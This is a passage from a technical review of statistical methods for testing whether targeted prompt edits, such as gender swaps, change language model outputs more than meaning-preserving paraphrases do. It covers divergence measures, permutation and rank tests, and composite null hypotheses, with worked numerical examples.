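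Recent flip rates for moral verdicts are low but imprecise. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios. Each family gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either way.

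### Flip rate, mutual information and phi

Yang and colleagues compare the flip rate, JSD and KL with two further measures for yes/no questions. Let $\hat p_{ab}$ be the share of prompts that receive answer $a$ before an edit and $b$ after it, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A dot in place of a letter means a sum over both answers, so $\hat p_{1\cdot}$ is the share of "yes" answers before the edit. Mutual information measures how much the original answers reveal about the later ones:

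$$MI = \sum_{a,b} \hat p_{ab}\,\log_2 \frac{\hat p_{ab}}{\hat p_{a\cdot}\,\hat p_{\cdot b}}$$

A higher value means a stronger association, but not necessarily agreement. A model that reversed every answer would score as highly as one that changed none. The phi coefficient tells these cases apart, because it is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers:

$$\phi = \frac{\hat p_{11} - \hat p_{1\cdot}\,\hat p_{\cdot 1}}{\sqrt{\hat p_{1\cdot}(1-\hat p_{1\cdot})\;\hat p_{\cdot 1}(1-\hat p_{\cdot 1})}}$$

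It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the answers are unrelated, and negative when the edit tends to reverse them.

Both measures depend heavily on how many answers are "yes" to begin with. Each row below describes 100 invented prompts.

| "Yes" both times | "No" both times | "Yes" to "no" | "No" to "yes" | Flip rate | MI (bits) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
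| 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.004 | −0.05 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.081 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 | Undefined |

The top two rows have the same flip rate, but phi falls from 0.80 to just below zero because nearly all the answers in the second row are "yes". In the last two rows, a single answer determines whether phi is perfect or can't be calculated.

This happens in real data. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each of 100 patients needed resources such as laboratory tests, and its answer was yes for 99. Removing the gender markers flipped one fewer answer than paraphrasing did, but the two edits differed by 1.00 in phi and 0.081 in mutual information. The last two rows differ by the same amounts if the software records an undefined phi as zero.

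When there are many versions of a prompt, researchers can instead measure how widely the answers are spread by calculating their entropy, which is 1 bit when answers are split evenly between two options. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and took one answer per paraphrase, without random sampling. The average entropy was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 bits for GPT-4. Unlike accuracy, entropy doesn't require a reference answer, but like the flip rate, it ignores probabilities when it is calculated from chosen answers.

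### How much power each measure has

Nobody knows the true effect of gender on a model's answers, so real data can't show how often a measure would detect it. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which they set the effect themselves. They began with the real output of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on three yes/no questions about the same 100 patients. For each prompt $i$ they calculated the log-odds of "yes", $z_i = \log(p_i^{\text{yes}}/p_i^{\text{no}})$, and added random noise to imitate the two kinds of edit:

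$$\text{targeted: } z_i + e_i + t_i \qquad\qquad \text{baseline: } z_i + e_i'$$

The terms $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are the effects of rewording, and both have standard deviation $\sigma$. The term $t_i$ is the additional effect of the concept, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{pert}}$. All three are normally distributed with mean zero. The simulation then converted the log-odds back into probabilities, computed JSD and KL directly from these, and drew random yes/no answers from them for the other three measures. Yang and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

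With $\sigma = 0.5$, JSD and KL detected moderate effects almost every time on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to whether the patient should visit a clinic. Flip rate, mutual information and phi rejected the null hypothesis only about 5% of the time, the rate expected if the concept had no effect. On the question with 99 "yes" answers, mutual information and phi detected nothing at any effect size, while JSD and KL still detected effects. When $\sigma_{\text{pert}}$ was zero and there was some rewording noise, the false positive rate averaged 0.043 and did not exceed 0.075 for any test.

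Flip rate, mutual information and phi have less power partly because they ignore probabilities and partly because the simulation draws each answer at random. If the probability of "yes" is 0.80 both times, two independent draws still differ 32% of the time. An experiment that always took the most probable answer would avoid this noise, so its flip rate might have more power than in the simulation.

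The simulation gives both edits the same amount of rewording noise, so its false positive rate shows only that the tests behave correctly when the baseline is well matched. It doesn't measure how often they would give false positives if the targeted edit changed more of the text than the paraphrase did.

JSD and KL have less power when the model is confident. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but subtracting 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.984. The JSD is about 20 times smaller in the second case. In the simulation, effects therefore had to be larger to reach the same power with the 70-billion-parameter model, whose answers were more confident.

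The measures also differ on real data. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 1,724 professional biographies and asked Qwen3-8B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The effect of the swap significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline when measured by JSD and KL, but not by flip rate (p = 0.093) or mutual information (p = 0.078). In a larger set of 4,472 biographies, the effect was significant on all four measures.

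The choice between JSD and KL matters most for large effects. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", so the answer should change completely. The average JSD exceeded the baseline by 0.70 for the smaller Llama model and 0.95 for the larger one, close to its maximum of 1. The average KL exceeded its baseline by 7.7 and 19.6. KL can still distinguish effects whose JSD is near the maximum, but a single prompt with a KL of 50 adds as much to the average as 500 prompts with a KL of 0.1. JSD is therefore the safer default for averages over many prompts.

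### Direct measurements of probability shifts

Few studies measure how much formatting alone changes the output distribution, but Yang and colleagues report both JSD and flip rates for paraphrases of the MedQA diagnosis questions. Paraphrasing one sentence produced an average JSD of 0.096 in the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.032 in the 70-billion-parameter one, with flip rates of 14.1% and 6.0%. On a question with two options, a JSD of 0.096 corresponds, for example, to one option's probability falling from about 0.80 to 0.45. Since most answers didn't flip, the average probably reflects large shifts on a minority of questions.

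Separators can have a larger effect on questions without a correct answer, where accuracy can't be measured. *What's the Difference?* (2025) put 500 opinion questions to a model in three layouts. The model agreed with about half of the opinions when the prompt had line breaks between its parts or extra spaces, but disagreed with 92% when it had double vertical bars. The total variation between the two overall distributions is about 0.42, so at least about 42% of the answers must have flipped. The JSD is about 0.17 bits, but it isn't comparable with the MedQA figures because it compares the totals rather than the probabilities for each question.

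*POSIX* (2024) compares the log-likelihoods of responses across versions of a prompt with the same intent. This works for responses of any length, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of versions. Adding parameters or instruction tuning didn't necessarily reduce sensitivity. Models were most sensitive to template changes on multiple-choice questions and to paraphrasing on open-ended tasks. A baseline made only of layout changes may therefore be too low for a study of open-ended responses.

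All these divergences depend on which outputs the researcher includes. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and 0.10 to everything else. After reformatting, it gives 0.40 to "A", 0.05 to "B" and 0.55 to everything else, mostly to "The". The total variation over the whole vocabulary is at least 0.45. If the researcher rescales the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to one, they are 0.89 and 0.11 in both formats, and the divergence is zero. The whole-vocabulary divergence is large because the model has started to answer in sentences, although its preference between the two options hasn't changed.

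*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) reports the probability that Llama-3.1 assigns to the label words. On film reviews, "negative" and "positive" had a combined probability of 2.5% with a minimal prompt and 53% with a prompt that included instructions. The share of that combined probability on "positive" fell from 75% to 57%. The minimal prompt specifies less of the task, so this comparison doesn't fairly represent meaning-preserving changes, but it shows how much of a probability shift can come from the form of the answer.

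A researcher can check for this by splitting JSD into contributions from individual tokens, since JSD is a sum over the vocabulary. In the high-divergence cases inspected in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JSD, and these were the beginnings of content words linked to the user's identity. If line breaks and words like "The" contribute most after a prompt is reformatted, the edit has mainly changed the form of the response.

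Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options to compare. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) builds a list by pooling the 20 most likely responses from every version of the prompt, then rescales their probabilities and computes JSD over the pool. Unless the researcher merges different wordings of the same answer, they count as separate responses, which would inflate both the baseline and the measured effect of the targeted edit.

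The divergence also depends on whether the model has trained on similar formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tests a training method that penalizes the JSD between a model's outputs under different templates. In Llama models, this method gave the lowest divergence of those compared on the validation set, but the advantage disappeared on the test set. In Qwen models, it didn't give the lowest divergence even on the validation set. If a model has been trained this way, a baseline built from familiar templates may be too low for a targeted edit to a prompt in an unfamiliar template.

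## Testing against repeated samples and against a set of rewordings

Once researchers have chosen a measure, they still need a rule for deciding when a divergence is large enough to count. The simplest null hypothesis is that the original prompt $x$ and the edited prompt $x'$ produce exactly the same output distribution:

$$H_0:\; P(\cdot\,|\,x) = P(\cdot\,|\,x')$$

Testing the null hypothesis requires only repeated responses to both prompts. This test accounts for sampling noise but not for surface form, so a change in punctuation can be enough to reject the hypothesis.

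### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test of this hypothesis for written responses, which have no fixed answer options to count. The test, called distribution-based perturbation analysis, works with any model that returns text. It has four steps.

1. Collect $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ responses to the edited one.
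2. Use an embedding model to convert each response into a vector $e(y)$ that represents its meaning. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s(y_i,y_j) = \frac{e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j)}{\|e(y_i)\|\,\|e(y_j)\|}$$

3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of responses to the original prompt, which gives a collection $P_0$. Then pair each response to the original with each response to the edited prompt, which gives $P_1$. The JSD between these two collections is the effect size, $\omega$.
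4. Pool all $2k$ responses, divide them at random into two groups of $k$, and calculate $\omega$ again. Repeat this $B$ times to find out how large $\omega$ gets when the labels mean nothing.

If the edit has no effect, a response to the original prompt should resemble a response to the edited prompt as closely as it resembles another response to the original. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an effect size at least as large as the real one:

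$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \omega_b \ge \omega_{\text{obs}}\}}{1 + B}$$

The added ones count the real division, which is one of the possible divisions. Without them, the p-value could be zero, which would be impossible if the researcher went through every division. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) estimates that most published p-values from such tests are too low by about $1/B$ for this reason.

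The random division has to move whole responses, not individual similarity scores. Each response contributes to many scores, so the scores are correlated and can't be shuffled independently. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method that assumed the scores were interchangeable, an error the 2025 version corrects.

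Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a health question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles and to change for four others: a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for a machine learning conference. The table counts the results with $p < 0.05$.

| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
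| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

The two larger models fit the expectation fairly well. For the smaller models, medical roles were as likely as other roles to give a significant result, which Rauba and colleagues interpret as a lack of robustness.

The effect size $\omega$ means little without the p-value, because two finite collections of scores almost never match, so $\omega$ is above zero even when the edit does nothing. With GPT-4, the medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant, and the robot had only 0.15. These figures also can't be compared with a JSD between answer options, because they describe similarity scores, not answers.

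Results also depend on the embedding model. The four medical roles were supposed to be harmless edits, and none had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with the embedding model used in the main experiment. All four had a significant effect with each of three other embedding models, but the effect sizes were only 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the child role. The medical roles probably did change the responses slightly, and the first embedding model was too coarse to detect it.

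### Why the simple null is too easy to reject

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm illustrate the problem in *Testing for LLM response differences* with a question about the statistician Ronald Fisher. They asked Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, whether he was great, writing his name as "RA Fisher" in one query and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. Over 168,700 responses to each query, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% of the time to the second, and the p-value was practically zero.

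The dots may not explain the whole difference, though. In the main text, both queries end with "Was he great?", but in the caption that reports the two rates, the second query ends with "Was he a great man?" Someone could admire Fisher's statistics and still answer the second question differently. In another of the paper's examples, where Gemma-2-2B explained why Fisher was a great statistician, only the dots changed, and a test with 100 responses per version still rejected equality more often than a user would want. The general point therefore holds, but the gap of 7.8 percentage points isn't a reliable measure of the dots' effect.

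Whatever caused the gap, the number of responses determines whether it is significant. The table shows the p-value from a standard two-sided test for observed rates of 0.870 and 0.948.

| Responses to each query | p-value |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.055 |
| 400 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | about 0.000000001 |

With 168,700 responses per query, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant at the 0.05 level. Almost any edit moves the probabilities by that much.

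Yang and colleagues found the same weakness with medical questions. They took ten responses per prompt from two Llama 3.1 models and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those it didn't exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

The simple null suits some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a provider has altered its prompt may care about any difference, even a small one. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a similar permutation test, Prompt Detective, which checks whether a service is using a known system prompt. The test averages the embeddings of the responses to each task under two system prompts and compares the averages.

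For other purposes, control edits can supply a better threshold. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked for advice about heart disease and varied the patient's details. Control edits, such as a new name, shouldn't affect the advice, while target edits, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, should. They set the p-value threshold so that only 5% of the control edits counted as changes. At that threshold, they detected 23% of the target edits with Mistral-7B, the highest share among eight models. With GPT-3.5 they detected only 4%, so the target edits were no easier to detect than the control edits. Either GPT-3.5's advice hardly depended on the clinical details or the test had too little power to show that it did.

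### A null hypothesis that covers a set of rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues build the user's list of equivalent queries into the null hypothesis itself. Here $\mathcal{P}_0$ is the set of "yes" rates that these queries produce. If $p'$ is the rate for the query being tested, the composite null is

$$H_0:\; p' \in \mathcal{P}_0 \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A:\; p' \notin \mathcal{P}_0$$

To simplify the analysis, they treat $\mathcal{P}_0$ as the whole interval from its lowest rate, $a$, to its highest, $b$. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the test draws $m$ rewordings at random from the list and collects $r$ responses to each, along with $r$ responses to the test query. The statistic is the smallest gap between the test query's estimated rate and that of any sampled rewording:

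$$T = \min_{j}\,|\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis when $T$ is larger than a threshold $\epsilon$, which requires the test query to differ by more than $\epsilon$ from every rewording in the sample.

With too few rewordings, the sample could miss part of the range, and a harmless query would then look unusual. Suppose for now that the true rates are known and spread evenly between $a$ and $b$. A harmless query is most at risk when its rate is at one end of the range, because rewordings can be close to it on only one side. Each sampled rewording then has a probability of $\epsilon/(b-a)$ of being within $\epsilon$ of it. The probability that all $m$ rewordings are further away, which would cause a false alarm, is

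$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{b-a}\right)^m$$

Keeping this at or below the significance level $\alpha$ requires

$$m \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{|\log \alpha|}{\left|\log\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{b-a}\right)\right|} \right\rceil$$

For example, suppose the rates run from 0.4 to 0.6, the threshold is 0.05 and the significance level is 0.1. Each rewording has a 25% chance of being close enough, so the false-alarm rate with $m$ rewordings is $0.75^m$. Eight rewordings give 0.1001, just above the significance level, and nine give 0.075, so the test needs at least nine. With a threshold of 0.02, it would need 22.

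Using more rewordings than necessary has a drawback. The next table shows how often the example test rejects the null hypothesis for queries at or beyond the upper end of the range, still assuming the rates are known.

| True rate of the test query | 9 rewordings | 18 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (inside the null) | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.62 | 23% | 5% |
| 0.64 | 63% | 40% |
| 0.65 or more | 100% | 100% |

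With 18 rewordings, at least one is more likely to have a rate near 0.6, which is close to a query's rate of 0.62. Extra rewordings help if the researcher also lowers the threshold. With 22 rewordings and a threshold of 0.02, the test would always detect a rate of 0.62.

In practice, all the rates are estimates. The more rewordings there are, the greater the chance that one estimate will land near the test query's rate by accident and hide a real difference. Acharyya and colleagues show that $r$ has to grow faster than $m^2$ for the test to work as intended. Their sufficient condition for a valid test is

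$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon - \sqrt{\log r / r}}{b-a}\right)^m + \frac{2m}{\sqrt{r}} \;\le\; \alpha$$

In the example, nine rewordings need about 2.2 million responses each to meet this condition, or roughly 20 million in total. Thirteen need about 221,000 each, or 2.9 million in total. Much smaller samples would probably be adequate, since the condition is deliberately cautious. With 10,000 responses, the standard error of a rate near 0.5 is only 0.005, a tenth of the threshold.

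### Fisher as statistician, geneticist and eugenicist

Acharyya and colleagues applied this test to the query "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" Their list of equivalent queries varied the form of his name, added or omitted the title "Professor", replaced "was a" with "worked as a", and replaced "statistician" with "biostatistician". They then tested three queries that weren't on the list. One changed only "RA" to "R.A.", and the other two also changed Fisher's profession, to geneticist or eugenicist.

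The test rarely rejected the version with dots. It usually rejected the eugenicist version, even with a small budget, but reliably rejected the geneticist version only with a large one. Readers would expect this order, because Fisher's views on eugenics are controversial, whereas his work in genetics is widely admired. However, the test met its condition for validity only with budgets of at least 2 million responses, so rejections with smaller budgets are weaker evidence.

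The experiment took about 24 million calls to Llama-3-8B, a figure Acharyya and colleagues round down to 20 million. The calls took around 100 hours on a single processor and cost about $200. Making this many calls is affordable for one short question to a small model, but not for hundreds of long prompts to a frontier model.

The result also depends on the user's list, which includes "biostatistician" as an equivalent of "statistician" but leaves out "geneticist". All three words describe Fisher's work, and a user who had included "geneticist" would have found no difference.

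The test also estimates the range unreliably. It collects 50 responses to each of 20 rewordings in a pilot sample, then uses the lowest and highest rates as the ends of the range. In one run, these were 0.898 and 1, a difference of 0.102. But if all 20 rewordings had a true rate of 0.95, sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.11. The pilot sample is therefore too small to distinguish real sensitivity from noise, and an inflated range makes a real effect harder to detect. In that run, the threshold was 0.085, so the test query's rate had to differ from that of every sampled rewording by more than 8.5 percentage points.

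The formula for $m$ assumes that the rates are spread evenly over the range, but a histogram of the estimated rates is clearly uneven, as Acharyya and colleagues acknowledge. This unevenness can raise the false-alarm rate considerably. In the earlier example, 25% of rewordings were within 0.05 of a query at the end of the range. If the true share were 5%, there would be a 63% chance ($0.95^9$) that none of nine rewordings came that close, although the researcher believed that the false-alarm rate was below 10%.

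They also suggest a way to avoid estimating the range. If the model's response to an edit is limited by the size of the edit, then

$$|p - p_0| \;\le\; c\,d(q, q_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two queries and $c$ is a constant. The researcher would then only need to know $c$. But nobody does, and FormatSpread's results suggest that it could be very large, since formats one change apart were hardly more alike in accuracy than formats further apart.

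### Ranking the targeted edit among neutral ones

A rank test avoids the range, the threshold and the assumption about evenly spread rates. The researcher prepares $K$ meaning-preserving versions of the prompt and measures the divergence of each from the original, $D_1,\dots,D_K$. The researcher does the same for the targeted edit, which has divergence $D_{\text{target}}$, and counts how many neutral versions have a divergence at least as large:

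$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : D_k \ge D_{\text{target}}\}}{K+1}$$

The formula has the same form as the p-value for random permutations. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and proofs for that p-value. If two of 19 rewordings change the output more than a gender swap does, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15.

The smallest p-value this test can produce is $1/(K+1)$, when the targeted edit has the largest divergence. A researcher needs at least 19 neutral versions to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With ten versions, the p-value can't fall below 0.09, however large the effect is. Testing several edits requires more neutral versions. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For eight edits, such as their eight roles, the threshold would be 0.05/8, and the rank test would need 159 neutral versions.

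The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the concept has no effect of its own, the targeted edit's divergence is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The divergences aren't independent, because they all share the same original prompt, but the test doesn't require independence. It does require the researcher to use the same number of responses, scoring and settings for every version. The neutral versions also have to resemble the targeted edit in everything except the concept, including how much of the text they change.

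Selection can also break the assumption. A researcher who tries five ways of swapping the patient's gender and keeps the one with the largest effect has to select the neutral versions in the same way, for instance by generating them in groups of five and keeping the one with the largest effect from each group.

The rank test can also be used on written responses, where it adds the baseline of rewordings that distribution-based perturbation analysis lacks. The researcher would calculate $\omega$ for each neutral version and for the targeted edit, then rank the values. With 19 neutral versions and 20 responses to each prompt, this takes 420 responses, counting those to the original and to the targeted edit. Sampling noise would inflate every $\omega$ to a similar extent, so it would reduce the test's power without making it invalid. Yang and colleagues, who use one paraphrase of each prompt,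 mention testing against a distribution of acceptable edits as future work.

The minimum of 19 applies to one prompt, or to one set of formats used throughout a dataset. With many prompts, each can have fewer neutral versions because the results can be combined across prompts. For example, suppose there are 100 patient descriptions, each with its own 19 paraphrases. If gender has no effect, the gender swap should rank first for about five of them. If the results for different patients are also independent, the probability that it ranks first for ten or more is about 3%.

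### When prompts share the same rewordings

That independence is easy to lose. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, study simulated market research, in which a model answers as shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. They took 50 ways of expressing a wish to buy sneakers, divided them into two groups, and compared the groups as if they were advertising two products. Every significant difference is therefore a false alarm. (One rewording mentions "running shoes", which some shoppers might consider a different product, but the random division puts such cases in either group.)

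The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each message. With 50 simulated shoppers and a significance level of 0.05, it produced false alarms in 44% to 68% of trials with four Mistral models, because a rewording tends to push many shoppers in the same direction. If "trainers" draws more "yes" answers than "sneakers", it does so for a large part of the group, so the 50 shoppers no longer provide 50 independent observations.

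Helm and Priebe's solution is to treat the rewordings as the observations. They pair each rewording of message A with one of message B and average the difference in "yes" rates over all $N$ shoppers:

$$\hat d_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat p^A_{ij} - \hat p^B_{ij}\right)$$

The test statistic is the mean of $\hat d_j$ over the $M$ pairs. The sign of each $\hat d_j$ is randomly reversed many times, and the p-value is the fraction of these trials in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. This test reduced the false-alarm rate for the same models to between 2% and 8%.

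This test also needs a minimum number of rewordings. With $M$ pairs there are $2^M$ patterns of signs, and at least two of them, the observed pattern and its mirror image, give a mean as extreme as the observed one. The smallest exact p-value is therefore $2/2^M$. For five pairs it is 0.0625, so the test needs at least six to reach 0.05. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five pairs in up to 67% of trials where the products differed. An exact test couldn't have produced those results, so their figures for five pairs overstate the exact test's power.

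Their comparison of ways to allocate model calls is still useful. With five rewordings and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, raising the number of responses per shopper and rewording from 5 to 20 left the power at 0.16. Using the same number of calls for 20 rewordings with five responses each raised it to 0.67. More responses reduce sampling noise, but they can't show how much the result depends on the choice of wording. The composite-null test requires far more responses than rewordings because its statistic is a minimum, which one noisy estimate can determine. In an average, the noise in different estimates can cancel out.

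### Thresholds from the range, a quantile or the mean

The tests differ in which feature of the rewordings they use as the threshold. The composite null uses the range, the rank test uses a quantile, and Yang and colleagues use the mean. For each prompt $x_i$, they take the divergence $d$ caused by the targeted edit $x_i'$ and subtract the divergence caused by a paraphrase $x_i''$:

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i') - d(x_i, x_i'')$$

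A one-sided paired t-test then shows whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is significantly above zero.

| Threshold | What the targeted edit has to do | Effect of collecting more data |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Produce an output outside the range for acceptable rewordings | More rewordings can only widen the range |
| 95th percentile | Produce a larger divergence than about 95% of rewordings do | More rewordings make the percentile more precise |
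| Mean | Produce a larger divergence than a rewording does on average | More prompts make smaller differences significant |

The range is the most demanding threshold and the easiest to distort. Like the spread in accuracy, it tends to grow as the researcher samples more rewordings, and one unusual rewording can determine it, as the question mark did for Gemma in the delimiter tests by Su and colleagues. A range is appropriate when the user would accept every rewording on the list and wants to flag only outputs that none of them could produce.

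A quantile is less sensitive to one odd rewording and suits claims about a particular prompt, but it can miss a small, consistent effect. Suppose rewording produces divergences between 0 and 0.10, and swapping the patient's gender adds 0.01 to the divergence for every patient. For most patients, the divergence after the gender swap would still be well within the usual range, so the rank test would not detect the effect. Averaging over 1,000 patients would make the extra 0.01 easy to detect.

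The mean is therefore the better threshold for claims about a model's general behaviour, such as whether it tends to treat men and women differently. As with the simple null, its drawback is that even a tiny excess becomes significant with enough prompts. Suppose the targeted edit exceeds the paraphrase by only 0.002 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. With 100 prompts, the average is half a standard error above zero, which is not significant. With 10,000 prompts, it is five standard errors above. An excess that small could come from the gender swap changing slightly more of the text than the paraphrase did. The researcher therefore needs to match the two edits closely and report the size of the excess as well as the p-value.

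## Comparing a targeted edit with a paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues pair every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the prompt's tokens but keeps its meaning. They justify the pairing with an argument from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies when a difference in outcomes counts as the effect of a treatment.

### Why a gender swap is a compound treatment

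The argument has four steps.

1. A language model receives only text, so a researcher can change a patient's gender only by changing words.
2. There are many ways to write the same gender, such as "28F", "a 28-year-old woman" or simply "she".
3. Models often respond differently to two wordings with the same meaning.
4. A gender swap can therefore change the output through the new gender and through the new wording, and the output alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

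Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment comes in several versions. They normally assume that each person has only one potential outcome under each treatment, but *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that a person may have several if the treatment has more than one version. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula. These differences may affect the baby's weight at three months, so "the effect of starting to breastfeed" could refer to several different effects.

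The versions don't have to be identical. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, it is enough that the differences between them have no meaningful effect on the outcome. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. If $Y_i(a,k)$ is the model's output for prompt $i$ when wording $k$ expresses gender $a$, the assumption is

$$Y_i(a,k) = Y_i(a,k') \quad \text{for all wordings } k \text{ and } k'$$

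Here is an invented case in which it fails. The figures are a model's probability of recommending a clinic visit for the same symptoms.

| How the prompt gives the gender | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| "28F" or "28M" | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "28-year-old woman" or "28-year-old man" | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Changing the woman to a man lowers the probability by 0.04 with the abbreviation and raises it by 0.01 with the full phrase. Both figures are correct, but neither is the effect of gender in general. Yang and colleagues call such an effect ill-defined because it doesn't specify which prompt to compare with the original.

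Yang and colleagues accept that replacing "F" with "M" is about as precise as a treatment can be, and a researcher can report its effect. Attributing that effect to gender is harder to justify, since the edit also changes which words appear and how common they are.

Researchers in causal inference have proposed three remedies. A researcher can define the treatment so narrowly that the remaining versions are interchangeable, show that the effect is stable across versions, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. Yang and colleagues take the last approach. Their test measures an average effect of the wordings they happened to use, as they acknowledge, and doesn't isolate the effect of gender itself. To make a broader claim, a researcher could express gender in several ways and repeat the test for each.

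### The procedure

The comparison has five steps.

1. Make the targeted edit and measure its size. The size is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original prompt into the edited one, divided by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original prompt, changing the same share of its tokens. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.2. They told it how much each attempt had changed and gave it up to 50 attempts to get within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If it never did, they normally kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target.
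3. Give all three prompts to the model under test and record its output distributions.
4. Calculate the divergence between the original and the targeted edit, and between the original and the paraphrase.
5. Subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's, and test whether the average difference across prompts is above zero.

The paired t-test divides the average difference, $\bar{\Delta}$, by its standard error:

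$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $N$ is the number of prompts. The test is one-sided because an edit that changes the output less than a paraphrase does is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to the concept.

The paraphrasing loop selects attempts only by how many tokens they change. It doesn't use the responses of the model under test, so it can't favour paraphrases that happen to change those responses a lot or a little.

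Flip rate, mutual information and phi each give one figure for the whole dataset, so there are no per-prompt differences to average. For these measures, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw $N$ prompts at random from the original $N$, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's targeted edit and paraphrase together. They then calculate how far the targeted edit's figure exceeds the paraphrase's, and repeat the process 1,000 times. For the flip rate, the p-value is the share of draws in which the targeted edit's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

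### A worked example with five patients

The numbers in this example are invented. A model estimates the probability that each of five patients should visit a clinic, and the researcher measures Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) in bits.

| Patient and swap | Original | After swap | After paraphrase | JSD, swap | JSD, paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, woman to man | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.0349 | 0.0097 | 0.0252 |
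| B, man to woman | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.0097 | 0.0174 | −0.0077 |
| C, woman to man | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0290 | 0.0018 | 0.0272 |
| D, woman to man | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.0144 | 0.0066 | 0.0078 |
| E, man to woman | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.0019 | 0.0075 | −0.0056 |

The average divergence is 0.0180 for the gender swap, about twice the 0.0086 for the paraphrase. Across the five patients, the average difference is 0.0094, with a standard deviation of 0.0165. Dividing 0.0094 by 0.0165/√5 gives a t of 1.27 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.14, so five patients are too few to rule out chance. With 20 patients and the same average and standard deviation, the p-value would be about 0.01.

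This calculation requires probabilities. If a closed model doesn't provide them, the researcher can estimate them from repeated answers, but the estimates are noisy. With ten answers to each of two prompts, and a true probability of 0.5 for both, sampling noise alone produces an average JSD of about 0.039 bits, more than twice the average effect of the gender swap in the example. The noise inflates both divergences by a similar amount, so it largely cancels in the subtraction, but the researcher will need many more answers or prompts to detect the same effect. Long open-ended responses are also difficult to compare this way, because the next-token probabilities don't describe the response as a whole.

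A simple model shows when subtracting the paraphrase's divergence removes the effect of the wording. Suppose the new wording in the targeted edit shifts the log-odds of "yes" by $e$, the new gender shifts them by $t$, and the paraphrase shifts them by $e'$. For small shifts, JSD is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. If $e$ averages zero and is independent of $t$, and $e'$ varies as much as $e$, then

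$$\mathbb{E}[(e+t)^2] - \mathbb{E}[e'^2] = \mathbb{E}[t^2]$$

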